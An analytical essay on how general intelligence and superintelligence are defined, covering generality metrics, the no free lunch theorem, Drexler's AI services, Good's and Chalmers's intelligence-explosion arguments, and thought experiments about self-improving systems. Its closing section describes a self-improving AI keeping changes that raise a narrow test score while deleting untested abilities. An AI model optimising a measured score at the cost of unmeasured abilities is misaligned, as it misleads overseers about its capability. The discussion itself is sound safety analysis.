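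On their definition, a fully general system can do every task up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system gets right. Then

- capability Ψ = the area under the curve ψ(*h*)
- *M* = the area under the curve *h* × ψ(*h*)
- spread *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)
- generality = 1 / *S*

A system's spread is zero if it solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. The spread grows if the system solves harder tasks while failing easier ones. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and three systems take the same tests.

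| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Patchy | half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Lopsided | nothing up to 5, everything above it | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three have the same capability. A system that solved everything up to difficulty 1 would also have infinite generality, because the measure doesn't depend on the highest difficulty a system can handle.

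Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and programs. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs had to continue or complete series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some hard series that fit such progressions, but not some easy series that followed other patterns.

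Greater capability did not usually come with less generality. Among 496 people who solved mazes, the correlation between the two was practically zero (0.03). Of all 13 correlations in the paper, which also covered chess programs, video games and apes, only one was clearly negative, at −0.32. This is some evidence against the idea that greater capability always means less generality. But most of the tests covered a narrow range of tasks, such as mazes, and they compared different individuals, so they can't show what would happen to one system as it improved.

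The result also depends on how the examiner defines difficulty. People find tying a shoelace easy and solving equations hard, while for computers it has been the other way round. On a human scale of difficulty, a program that could only solve equations would succeed at hard tasks and fail easy ones. If difficulty meant the computing power needed, the same program might appear to solve the easy tasks and fail the harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend measuring difficulty from the task itself where possible, for example by the number of things a solver has to remember.

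*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* takes a simpler approach and divides generality into six levels. It places four systems on the scale.

| Level | Range of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | none | |
| G.1 | one task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a family of related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | several areas that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
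| G.4 | most areas of human thought | |
| G.5 | every human cognitive task | |

The paper places Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on the same level as the older ChatGPT-3.5, but rates it higher for autonomy, effect on the world and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. A developer can therefore make a system considerably more useful without moving it up the scale. The scale doesn't specify how well a system must do a task to have mastered it, so two people could place the same system on different levels.

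### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. Calculus feels like a great intellectual achievement, but computers mastered it decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

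LeCun had made a similar argument in 2019, in remarks that Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If someone cut these fibres in an infant and reconnected them in a random order that then stayed fixed, the brain would still receive all the information. But LeCun thinks it would never learn to see as well, because its wiring relies on neighbouring signals coming from neighbouring parts of the picture.

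Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning. His claim was about what a brain could learn in principle, and he thought it also applied to the large models behind today's AI. On the chess example, he said Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

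Goldfeder and colleagues, with LeCun among them, answered in February 2026 that they had not confused the two ideas, because people are neither general nor universal. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write. They also doubt that a brain is even approximately a universal computer. A brain with limited memory could handle very few of all possible problems. For example, a picture with ten black or white pixels can take 1,024 forms, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to label every form "yes" or "no". No brain could store more than a negligible share of those labellings.

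The two sides agree about most of the facts. Hassabis grants that a finite system must specialize, and Goldfeder and colleagues call the range of things people can do or quickly learn "incredible". Whether to call that range "general" is a question about words. They may still disagree about how much a brain or an AI model can do beyond what it is fitted for. People can learn chess even though they didn't evolve to play it, which supports Hassabis, but they remain much worse at it than a machine designed for it, which supports Goldfeder and colleagues.

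### What the no free lunch theorem rules out

Hassabis's concession and LeCun's argument both draw on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s. Suppose a program has to learn which of three mushrooms are poisonous. If Y stands for poisonous and N for safe, there are eight possibilities: YYY, YYN, YNY, YNN, NYY, NYN, NNY and NNN. Someone tells the program that the first mushroom is poisonous and the second is safe. Only YNY and YNN fit, so the third mushroom could still be poisonous or safe. Any other labels for the first two mushrooms would also leave both options open for the third. If all eight possibilities were equally likely at the start, the program has a 50% chance of being right about the third mushroom, the same as a mushroom expert or a coin flip.

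The theorem extends this to any number of cases. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner then averages 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this result assumes every labelling is equally likely, in which case the training data provide no evidence about anything outside them. Under that assumption, eating a thousand safe mushrooms of one kind would tell you nothing about whether the next one is safe.

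In such a world, specialists would do no better than generalists. Someone who uses the theorem to defend specialists must also assume that some labellings are more likely than others. A specialist can then do well by favouring the likely ones, but so can a generalist if the same sort of labelling is likely in many fields.

Real data favour some labellings because they contain patterns, which a computer can use to write the data more briefly. Random labels can almost never be shortened this way. The chance of saving *k* bits or more is at most 2^(1−*k*), or about one in 500,000 for 20 bits. Goldblum and colleagues tested real labels by training neural networks to predict them. The trained network and a list of corrections are enough to recover the labels. For most of the datasets, which included photographs and tables of figures, their combined description was much shorter than the raw labels,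 so the researchers could reject with great confidence the idea that those labels were random.

Patterns also change the mushroom case. Mushrooms that grow side by side often belong to the same species, so suppose that YYY and NNN each have a 30% chance, and that the other six possibilities share the remaining 40% equally. If the first two mushrooms are poisonous, the third has a 30 / (30 + 6.7), or about 82%, chance of being poisonous too. A learner that expects the pattern to continue would do equally well if the first two were safe, so it doesn't have to know in advance which kind of mushroom it will find.

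Another limit holds whatever the probabilities are. For any program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and always produce the opposite of its prediction. The first program will be wrong every time, however much time and memory it has, even though a computer produced the whole sequence. So no program can literally learn everything computable. In a 2014 essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls results of this kind uninteresting, because nobody needs a system that performs well in every environment, and good performance in most of them would be enough. That seems a fair reply, and Hassabis could make it too.

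### Chollet and Yudkowsky on coins and octopuses

In a 2017 essay, Chollet used the no free lunch theorem to argue against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. He said that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that every intelligent system we know is highly specialized, including humans, who are specialized in being human just as octopuses are in being octopuses. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

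Yudkowsky answered with a series of coin flips in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. For a coin that really does land heads 73% of the time, nothing can beat it. Another predictor uses a rule from the 18th century. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next flip a chance of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before the first flip, this rule gives heads a probability of 50%. After 73 heads and 27 tails, it gives 74/102, or 72.5%, almost the same as the specialist's 73%. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the rule will give about 8% after a hundred flips, while the specialist will still give 73%. The general rule is a little less accurate at first on the specialist's coin, but it can handle coins of every bias.

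A person is more general still. Someone who sees heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails will soon guess what comes next, while the rule only learns that a third of the flips are heads. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, above people. It could learn any pattern that a short program produces, but no computer can run it in full. If the coin is fair, none of these predictors does much worse than guessing. Yudkowsky argues that some methods are more general than others in a world with patterns, even though all methods are equal when averaged over every possible sequence.

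Yudkowsky made the same point about people and octopuses. People have walked on the Moon, which nobody evolved to do, because enough of what they knew about the Earth was also true there. A person's brain might fail to control an octopus's body directly, but he would expect people to learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes.

Yudkowsky is right that the theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence. But he concedes that the specialist's head start matters if the first few flips matter a lot. A newborn foal has to stand within hours, so a slow, general way of learning to walk would be no use to it. Specialists should therefore do best where mistakes do serious harm and the task never changes.

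By 2019 Chollet's position was closer to Yudkowsky's. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet accepts that the tasks we meet in our universe are not a random sample of all possible problems, and describes general intelligence as a spectrum. He also thinks we may build systems with a broader scope than people. He still regards people as specialized, and one of his examples is hard to explain otherwise. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb, even though a computer needs only a small change to switch between the two problems.

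### Why specialists often win

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the theorem, but their better arguments are about resources. If a developer spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more tasks, each task gets less. They compare this with biology, where a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Users make AI systems compete in a similar way, because they choose whichever system does their job best. AIXI overtakes any specialized algorithm as the tests broaden, but even AIXI can lose to a specialized algorithm on a particular set of tests.

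Tasks can also interfere with each other inside a single network. Suppose one of its weights would ideally be 2 for translating French and 6 for reading X-rays. Training on both might leave it at 4, which suits neither. Researchers call this negative transfer. A specialist avoids it, and can also take shortcuts that would fail elsewhere. Planning for arbitrary situations quickly becomes too hard for any computer in the worst case, but a robot that only sorts parcels never faces most of those situations.

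Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose the architecture and training for that one task, and in 2021 it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system that also had to fold laundry would not match it. AlphaFold is good evidence that concentrating on one problem can produce a breakthrough, but weaker evidence that a generalist must do worse, because nobody gave a general system the same effort and data.

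Armstrong's 2014 essay raises a more extreme possibility, that a generalist might be "pitifully inadequate" next to a specialist. He imagines systems with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the three scores multiplied together, so a very low score in one area does a lot of damage. Then he supposes that the following systems would all take the same effort to build:

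| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most lopsided system is the most powerful, even though the formula seems to favour balance. It still needs its two 5s, since a zero anywhere would leave it with no power. Armstrong concludes that the most effective and dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area. He also suggests that recursive self-improvement might be easier in a narrow area.

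The obvious response is to combine specialists. Joining one that scores 100, 5 and 5 to one that scores 5, 100 and 5 might give 100, 100 and 5, with a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes instead that different kinds of intelligence are hard to connect, and that the combination only reaches 21, 21 and 5. Its power is then 2,205, less than the single specialist's 2,500. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how much effort each ability takes and how well the abilities combine, and Armstrong made up the numbers for both. He described the idea as a possibility to take seriously and remained convinced that general intelligence can exist.

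Armstrong's evidence was that AI had made great progress in narrow areas, such as chess, quiz shows and driving, but very little in general intelligence. That was reasonable in 2014, but language models have since made it a poor argument. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution could produce any species specialized in them. This would be hard to explain if building a general intelligence and letting it specialize were a bad method. Armstrong answered that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, especially when each generation builds on the last, so human success doesn't necessarily show that more generality would achieve much more.

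### When breadth pays for itself

The argument from limited resources assumes that each task needs its own share. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power to divide among ten tasks. If nothing carries over from one task to another, each task gets 10 units, while a specialist's single task gets 100. But if the first 80 units used on any task would teach the same skills, such as reading and reasoning, the generalist needs to learn those skills only once and can divide the other 20 units among the ten tasks. Each task then benefits from 82 units, and the specialist's lead falls from 90 units to 18.

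Budgets are rarely equal either. Ten customers with 100 units each could pool them to pay for one system. After the shared 80 units, 920 would remain, or 92 for each task. Each customer would then benefit from 172 units, compared with 100 for a specialist of their own. The figures are invented, but they show that a generalist can beat specialists with smaller individual budgets if the tasks overlap enough.

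There is experimental evidence that different fields overlap. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned them into images, and gave them to networks designed for recognising pictures. The arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, so the networks' assumptions about pictures were no help, but the networks still found patterns that held for new data. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for simple patterns, which they also found in language models, including untrained ones with random weights. They think this preference helps explain why one type of network, the transformer, has replaced many older methods designed for a single field.

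The experiment is relevant to LeCun's example of the scrambled nerve because it suggests that a system fitted to one kind of data may still learn from another kind, though perhaps less well. It did not show that picture networks do as well on tables as methods designed for them, so it suggests only that the specialist's advantage has limits.

Limited resources can favour breadth. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that a system with fixed resources gains by covering the easy tasks in every area before attempting hard ones, if all the tasks are equally likely. Suppose an easy task takes 5 units of resources to master and a hard one takes 50. With 100 units, a system could master 20 easy tasks or two hard ones. The argument fails if the hard tasks are worth much more. For example, a company would give up 20 easy tasks for a system that could reliably discover new drugs.

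Developers can also reduce interference by giving a network separate parts. In the translation example, one part could keep its weight at 2 and another at 6, and the system would learn which to use for each request. Goldfeder and colleagues see such models as an admission that specialization is necessary. They also allow that a system which folds laundry might match AlphaFold if it "internally recovers specialization". This is a large concession, because a system that contains both a protein specialist and a laundry specialist, and reliably picks the right one, is a generalist to its users. Whether to call it one general system or a team of specialists is mostly a matter of wording.

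The no free lunch theorem applies even to a system that can choose among many algorithms, because its way of choosing is itself an algorithm. Yampolskiy is mistaken in thinking that such a system escapes the theorem altogether. If all labellings were equally likely, no way of choosing would help, but in the real world choosing works well. Goldblum and colleagues had a program test many learning methods on held-back data and keep whichever did best. Picking from a large number of methods did little harm, and the gains in accuracy quickly outweighed it. Practitioners therefore don't need to choose a specialist by hand for every problem, since a general procedure can do it.

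One reader of Armstrong's essay suggested that general intelligence may be mainly an ability to build specialized skills. On this view, people are general learners who turn themselves into specialists, like the accountant after thirty years of tax returns. This is close to both what Goldfeder and colleagues want from Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence and what Hassabis means by "general". Neither side has settled how much a system loses in practice at its best task by keeping the ability to learn others.

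Researchers could compare general and specialized systems on a task such as designing proteins that bind to chosen target molecules. They would test a general-purpose model alone, specialized biology models alone, and both together, giving each setup the same targets, number of designs and amount of computing, then count how many proteins worked in the laboratory. If the combination did best, laboratories would have a good reason to use both, and the general model's ability to work with specialized models would matter more than whether it could beat them.

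## By each definition, what would a self-improving system become?

Suppose an examiner tests an AI system in ten domains, from programming to law. The score in each domain is the percentage of skilled adults doing that kind of work whom the system outperforms. It scores 60 in every domain and can learn a new task from 100 examples. The system then rewrites itself for a year. At the end it scores 99 in two domains and 40 in the other eight, and it needs 1,000 examples to learn a new task.

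The system has become ten times worse at learning, and its plain average has fallen from 60 to (2 × 99 + 8 × 40) / 10 = 51.8. But if the two strong domains account for 70% of the economic value of all ten, its value-weighted score has risen from 60 to 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 40 = 81.3.

A second system becomes better than every human at every task people now do, and then stops learning. Its weights never change again, and it can't learn anything from the current session. We can call the first system Narrowed and the second Frozen.

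The table also includes the best-known definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The definition requires a system to far exceed people in virtually all domains of interest.

| Definition | Narrowed | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | AGI if "most" refers to value, but not if it refers to the number of domains | AGI for as long as the work stays the same |
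| Levels of performance (Morris and colleagues) | falls from Competent AGI to Emerging AGI | Superhuman, unless learning new skills is compulsory |
| Battery of ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | unclear, because the battery tests different abilities | at most 89 out of 100 |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | probably lower than before | high where its skills apply, low where it would have to learn |
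| Efficiency of acquiring skills (Chollet) | lower than before | zero for the finished system |
| Growth rate of ability (Wang and colleagues) | negative over the year by the plain average, positive by value | zero |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | further away than before | no, because it can't adapt |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | no | yes, if learning isn't one of the domains that matter |

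OpenAI's charter gives the oddest result. If the charter requires roughly the 99th percentile, as Morris and colleagues think, the system was not an AGI when it scored 60 in every domain. It becomes one while getting worse in eight of the ten domains, because the other two contain most of the valuable work. It drops on Morris and colleagues' levels, because most of its scores have fallen.

Frozen's classification depends on whether learning is one of the tasks. A system that can't learn can't outperform people at learning, so it can't be better than them at everything. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows an exception, but learning would be a large one, because most jobs change and people have to keep up with them.

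### Four ways for ability to grow

Wang, Liu and Dougherty classify systems by how their ability changes over time in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*. Their measure of intelligence is *S*′(*t*), the growth rate of the problem-solving score *S*(*t*). They distinguish four types, named after the colours of the lines on their graph:

- B-type (blue): the score is constant, so *S*′ is zero. All traditional software belongs here, because its programmers settled at the start what it can do.
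- P-type (pink): the score rises towards a ceiling, so *S*′ is positive but shrinks towards zero. The three researchers put most machine learning algorithms in this group.
- G-type (green): the score rises steadily without limit, so *S*′ is a positive constant. They put their own system, NARS, and many other AGI projects here.
- R-type (red): the score and its growth rate both rise exponentially. They include this type only as a possibility to discuss, and do not think anyone can build one.

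The formulas in this table are simple examples of the four types. Each cell gives the score, with the growth rate in brackets.

| Type | *S*(*t*) | *t* = 0 | *t* = 5 | *t* = 10 | *t* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 | 60 (0) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) |
| P | 100(1 − e^(−*t*/5)) | 0 (20) | 63 (7.4) | 86 (2.7) | 98 (0.4) |
| G | 10 + 5*t* | 10 (5) | 35 (5) | 60 (5) | 110 (5) |
| R | 2^(*t*/2) | 1 (0.3) | 5.7 (2.0) | 32 (11) | 1,024 (355) |

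Any of the four types can have the highest score at a given moment, depending on the numbers in the formulas. But Wang, Liu and Dougherty say that their order as learners is basically fixed, with B lowest, then P, G and R. In this example, that order holds only later on. The P-type's growth rate is 20e^(−*t*/5) and the G-type's is always 5, so the P-type learns faster until *t* = 5 × ln 4, or about 6.9. An examiner who measured learning rates at *t* = 5 would rank the P-type as the most intelligent and the exponential R-type third. At *t* = 10, the P-type would rank above only the B-type, which never learns. A definition based on the rate of learning therefore has to specify when to measure it, or over how long a period.

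The difference between the last two types also depends on the units. Suppose *S* counts the problems a system can solve, and the R-type's count doubles every two years. If the examiner instead reports the base-2 logarithm of the count, the score is *t*/2, which rises steadily. The R-type is then a G-type, although it solves the same problems. Woodrow's raw practice scores had a similar problem. The claim that no R-type system can exist therefore means little without a specified scale.

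If *S* is its plain average, Narrowed doesn't fit any of the four types, because its score fell, which never happens in any of them. Frozen might have followed any of the rising curves until it stopped learning, and it has been a B-type since.

### Superhuman skill with an ordinary way of thinking

Wang, Liu and Dougherty expect AI systems to outscore people, perhaps by a wide margin, without being a higher kind of intelligence. They base this on a distinction between the object level, which is a system's beliefs and skills, and the meta level, which is its methods for acquiring them. A system gets most of its beliefs and skills from experience, but its designers build in most of the methods. For example, NARS can learn any number of facts about birds while its rules for weighing evidence stay the same.

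More knowledge, more skills and more computing power can always raise the total score, so Wang, Liu and Dougherty see no reason for the score to stop at the human level. They don't expect an AI to outperform people at every task, since it may lack the right sensors or experience for some. Because the meta level stays as the designers specified it, people could still understand in principle how the system works.

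To be above humans at the meta level, a system would need a completely different way of thinking that was better for adaptation. The three researchers can't rule this out, but they have seen no solid evidence for it. They suspect that intelligence is a bit like the fullness of a glass, which can't increase much past full, and that people may already be near that limit. They think writers who expect higher levels are arguing by analogy with the levels below us and confusing gains in skill with gains in method.

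They also doubt that a program becomes special by rewriting its own code. Languages such as Lisp have allowed this for decades, and programs in other languages can get the same effects by changing their data. A system could try out many versions of its own learning methods and keep the best, but this would usually take too much time and memory, and a bad version could do serious damage. Evolution improved the human mind very slowly by a similar process, in which harmful changes usually killed the individuals that had them.

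Their own measure makes the ceiling hard to defend. If intelligence is *S*′, a system whose score follows 10 + 500*t* is a hundred times as intelligent as one whose score follows 10 + 5*t*, even if both think in the same way. The definition sets no limit on *S*′. The claim that people are near the top is therefore a separate hypothesis about methods of thinking, and it could be false even if *S*′ is the right measure.

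Speed alone could also make a great difference. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) reaches much the same conclusion by another route. Hall asks whether there is a level of learning ability at which a system can keep improving itself forever. Chimpanzees are clearly below it, since they would never build even a chimp-level AI, and individual people may be slightly below it too. But the scientific community seems to have no limit on what it can eventually learn, so Hall thinks a machine able to imitate one would have no limit either. People could then in theory understand anything the machines discovered, and the machines would differ from us only in quantity.

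The quantity could be very large. Hall assumed that the same money would buy a thousand times as much computing speed after ten years. By then, a program that began at human speed would read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Its familiar way of thinking would be little help to a person competing with it for a job.

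In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the organisation now called MIRI, put a similar objection to Wang. Muehlhauser defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, and offered to use another word for this capacity if Wang preferred. Wang had said that AGI of the kind Muehlhauser described would never be built. Muehlhauser asked why, and whether humans are close to a natural ceiling on achieving goals. Wang replied by discussing whether designers could make an AI safe by choosing its goals, and did not say whether such a ceiling exists. Muehlhauser's question about the ceiling is still a good one, because the answer does not depend on how intelligence is defined.

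### Good's argument and what it needs

The best-known argument for superintelligence concerns performance. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

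The argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, but it uses only the machine's ability to design AI. A system that was excellent at designing AI and hopeless at law could start the same process. However, it isn't enough for each machine to be slightly better than its designer, because the improvements might get smaller every time.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes three stages: AI of roughly human level; AI+, which is more intelligent than any human; and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. For this argument, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so that doubts about whether a machine really understands anything don't affect the conclusion.

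The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the system after 49 generations is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain stays below 22% however many generations there are. The two processes would be indistinguishable after one generation, because both start with a 10% gain.

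In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky illustrates the same issue with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. Yudkowsky asks what the corresponding number is for an AI that improves its own intelligence. If it is well below 1, progress slows to a stop. If it is slightly above 1, AI might speed up the economy gradually, and if it is far above 1, the result is an intelligence explosion. The physicists understood uranium well enough to calculate *k* in advance, but Yudkowsky says nobody understands thinking well enough to do the same for AI.

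Chalmers admits that the argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithm. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit people's ordinary judgements, by which an AI++ would be far more intelligent than us.

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. Chalmers responds by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires a capacity *G*, such as programming, that makes a system better at building systems with more *G*, and a capacity *H* that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that increases when *G* increases enough. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, *G* and *H* will both explode.

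Suppose Narrowed's two strong domains are programming and chip design. Its *G* has risen from 60 to 99, while its ability in medicine, law and six other domains has fallen, so *G* and *H* have diverged. If every later round goes the same way, the system will end up as a specialist.

But Chalmers points out that *G* doesn't have to come with *H* in the same system. It would be enough if systems with more *G* were better at building other systems with *H*. An AI that is a poor doctor but a brilliant programmer might write an excellent medical program. So we can't tell from Narrowed's own ten scores whether it is a dead end or one step from a system that scores 99 everywhere.

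Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

- Structural obstacles, where *G* stops feeding on itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit, or the gains might shrink. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to a limit, and takes shrinking gains more seriously.
- Correlation obstacles, where *G* grows but does not bring other important abilities with it.
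- Manifestation obstacles, where a system could build a better successor but doesn't. A war or a lack of energy might prevent it, or people and AI systems might not want to.

He considers the last group the most serious, and a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle in it. A definition of intelligence does not affect whether a government will ban the research.

Learning-based definitions set different requirements for superintelligence. In Wang's view, a system that learns steadily will reach any score given enough time, but a higher kind of intelligence would need a new way of thinking. Chollet's definition does not cap intelligence near the human level, so a system could in principle learn unfamiliar tasks from far less experience than people need.

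Such a learner might still be unskilled in most domains at any given time. To become superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, it would also have to study nearly everything and retain it. Learning fast may also conflict with learning so broadly. Hall describes an argument that fast learners must be narrow, because a system learns quickly by making strong assumptions, and strong assumptions suit fewer subjects. He replies that a community can try out many different assumptions even if each member cannot change its own.

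### Does learning have to come with competence?

Good and Bostrom both define a superintelligent machine by what it can do. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that such definitions conflate learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even though she may do nothing especially well, but they call an expert intelligent because he can solve difficult problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, he might still solve those problems brilliantly, and we would still call him intelligent.

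Learning and competence are closely linked in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a model, then release a fixed version that learns nothing more. They can also pool the experience of thousands of copies to train the next version, and users get its new skills by downloading it. On this view, Frozen is ordinary software, except that it is unusually capable. A company could leave it unchanged and improve its successor separately. Drexler thinks this makes powerful AI easier to control, because a system that doesn't change is more predictable.

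Drexler makes a similar point about the intelligence explosion, which many writers picture as one machine transforming itself. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, inventing training methods and writing benchmarks, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If specialized programs take over more and more of these tasks, AI technology could improve very quickly without any single program improving itself. He calls the result "comprehensive AI services", which would include a service for developing new services, a capacity he equates with general intelligence.

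Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report compares these services to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler doubted that it makes sense to train one system on everything in the world. He couldn't see what single reward would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, or why anyone would consider them one task.

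Five systems like Narrowed, each strong in a different pair of domains, would together cover all ten domains. Each system would average only 51.8, but users would get 99 in every domain if something reliably sent each job to the right system. Drexler's critics disagree with him most about whether real jobs can be divided this way, which is a factual question.

### Ngo's case for systems that generalize

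The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on the blog Thinking Complete. Ngo accepts that AI services may replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For instance, a program could learn from court documents to do most of a lawyer's work without understanding law as people do. But he doesn't expect services to remain the most capable kind of AI.

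One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it repeatedly and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how an "understanding" service could pass all this to an "essay-writing" service. A system might well have separate parts, but Ngo expects parts that develop freely during training to work better than parts people specify in advance.

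People also use most of the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services needed the same abilities, it would probably be more efficient to combine them in one system. That system would be even more useful if it could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo thinks it would then be an AGI rather than a service in Drexler's sense.

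The advantage should be greatest where examples are scarce. Ngo gives the example of running a company, where decisions depend on the industry, the competitors, the government and how all of these will change. There have been far too few chief executives to provide millions of training examples, so Ngo expects the best AI for the job to apply general skills acquired from other tasks. Slate Star Codex gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack, and reports Drexler's answer that even a system with broad knowledge and the ability to learn during a task would still be providing a service.

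If Ngo is right, Narrowed's strength in two domains doesn't make up for its reduced ability to learn new tasks. It now needs 1,000 examples to learn a new task, so it would be nearly useless for a job that has only 200 examples, which it could have learned a year earlier. It would do well only if the valuable work stayed within those two domains.

Developments since 2019 have partly supported both of them. A single language model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, which is closer to what Ngo expected than to a collection of separate services. But developers still usually release models with fixed weights and train their successors separately, much as Drexler described. Neither development shows whether one system or a team of specialists would do better at the superhuman level.

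### What only facts can settle

Yudkowsky writes that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality." He criticises Matt Mahoney's definition, under which an isolated program improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity rises. This complexity provably rises no faster than the logarithm of time, so self-improvement in Mahoney's sense must be extremely slow. But a program that worked on its own code for a week and then solved a famous problem in biology would have become far more capable, whatever had happened to its complexity. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

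Arguments about Narrowed and Frozen can go wrong in the same way, if someone takes a classification for a prediction.

| What a definition can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Narrowed is not a superintelligence. | Do systems that improve themselves usually become narrower? |
| Frozen has no intelligence if intelligence is the rate of learning. | Would it cope with a new disease or a new tax law? |
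| A much faster mind of the human kind is not a higher intelligence in Wang's sense. | How much could it achieve in a year? |
| Five specialists are not a single system, if a single system must have all the abilities itself. | Can people divide important jobs among them? |

After each round, an observer of a real self-improving system could record its score in every domain, the number of examples it needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and how good a successor it can build. Wang and Bostrom could agree on all three measurements and each predict the next round's results, but they might still describe the system differently.

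## How can self-improvement make a general system narrower?

A self-improving system usually keeps a change if it raises a score. Suppose the score comes entirely from programming tests, and a change would raise the system's ability in programming from 60 to 63 but lower its ability in law from 60 to 50. The system would keep the change, because the tests don't cover law. It might also delete the part that handles unfamiliar tasks, since the tests contain none and it runs faster without that part. After enough changes like these, it would resemble Narrowed, the system that ended up strong in two domains, weak in eight and slow to learn.

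A self-improving system can become narrower even if it is tested in every domain, when it accepts changes based only on the average score. Suppose each change adds 10 points to the same two of ten domains and subtracts 2 from the other eight. Three such changes turn ten scores of 60 into two 90s and eight 54s, while the average rises from 60 to 61.2. A developer could prevent this by rejecting any change that takes a domain noticeably below its original score. Comparing each version only with the one before it would not be enough, because a domain could lose one point twenty times without any single loss being noticeable.

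Developers can therefore prevent this kind of narrowing for any ability they measure. But they can easily leave the ability to learn out of their tests, because measuring it takes longer than checking answers to known questions.

### When every change looks like a gain

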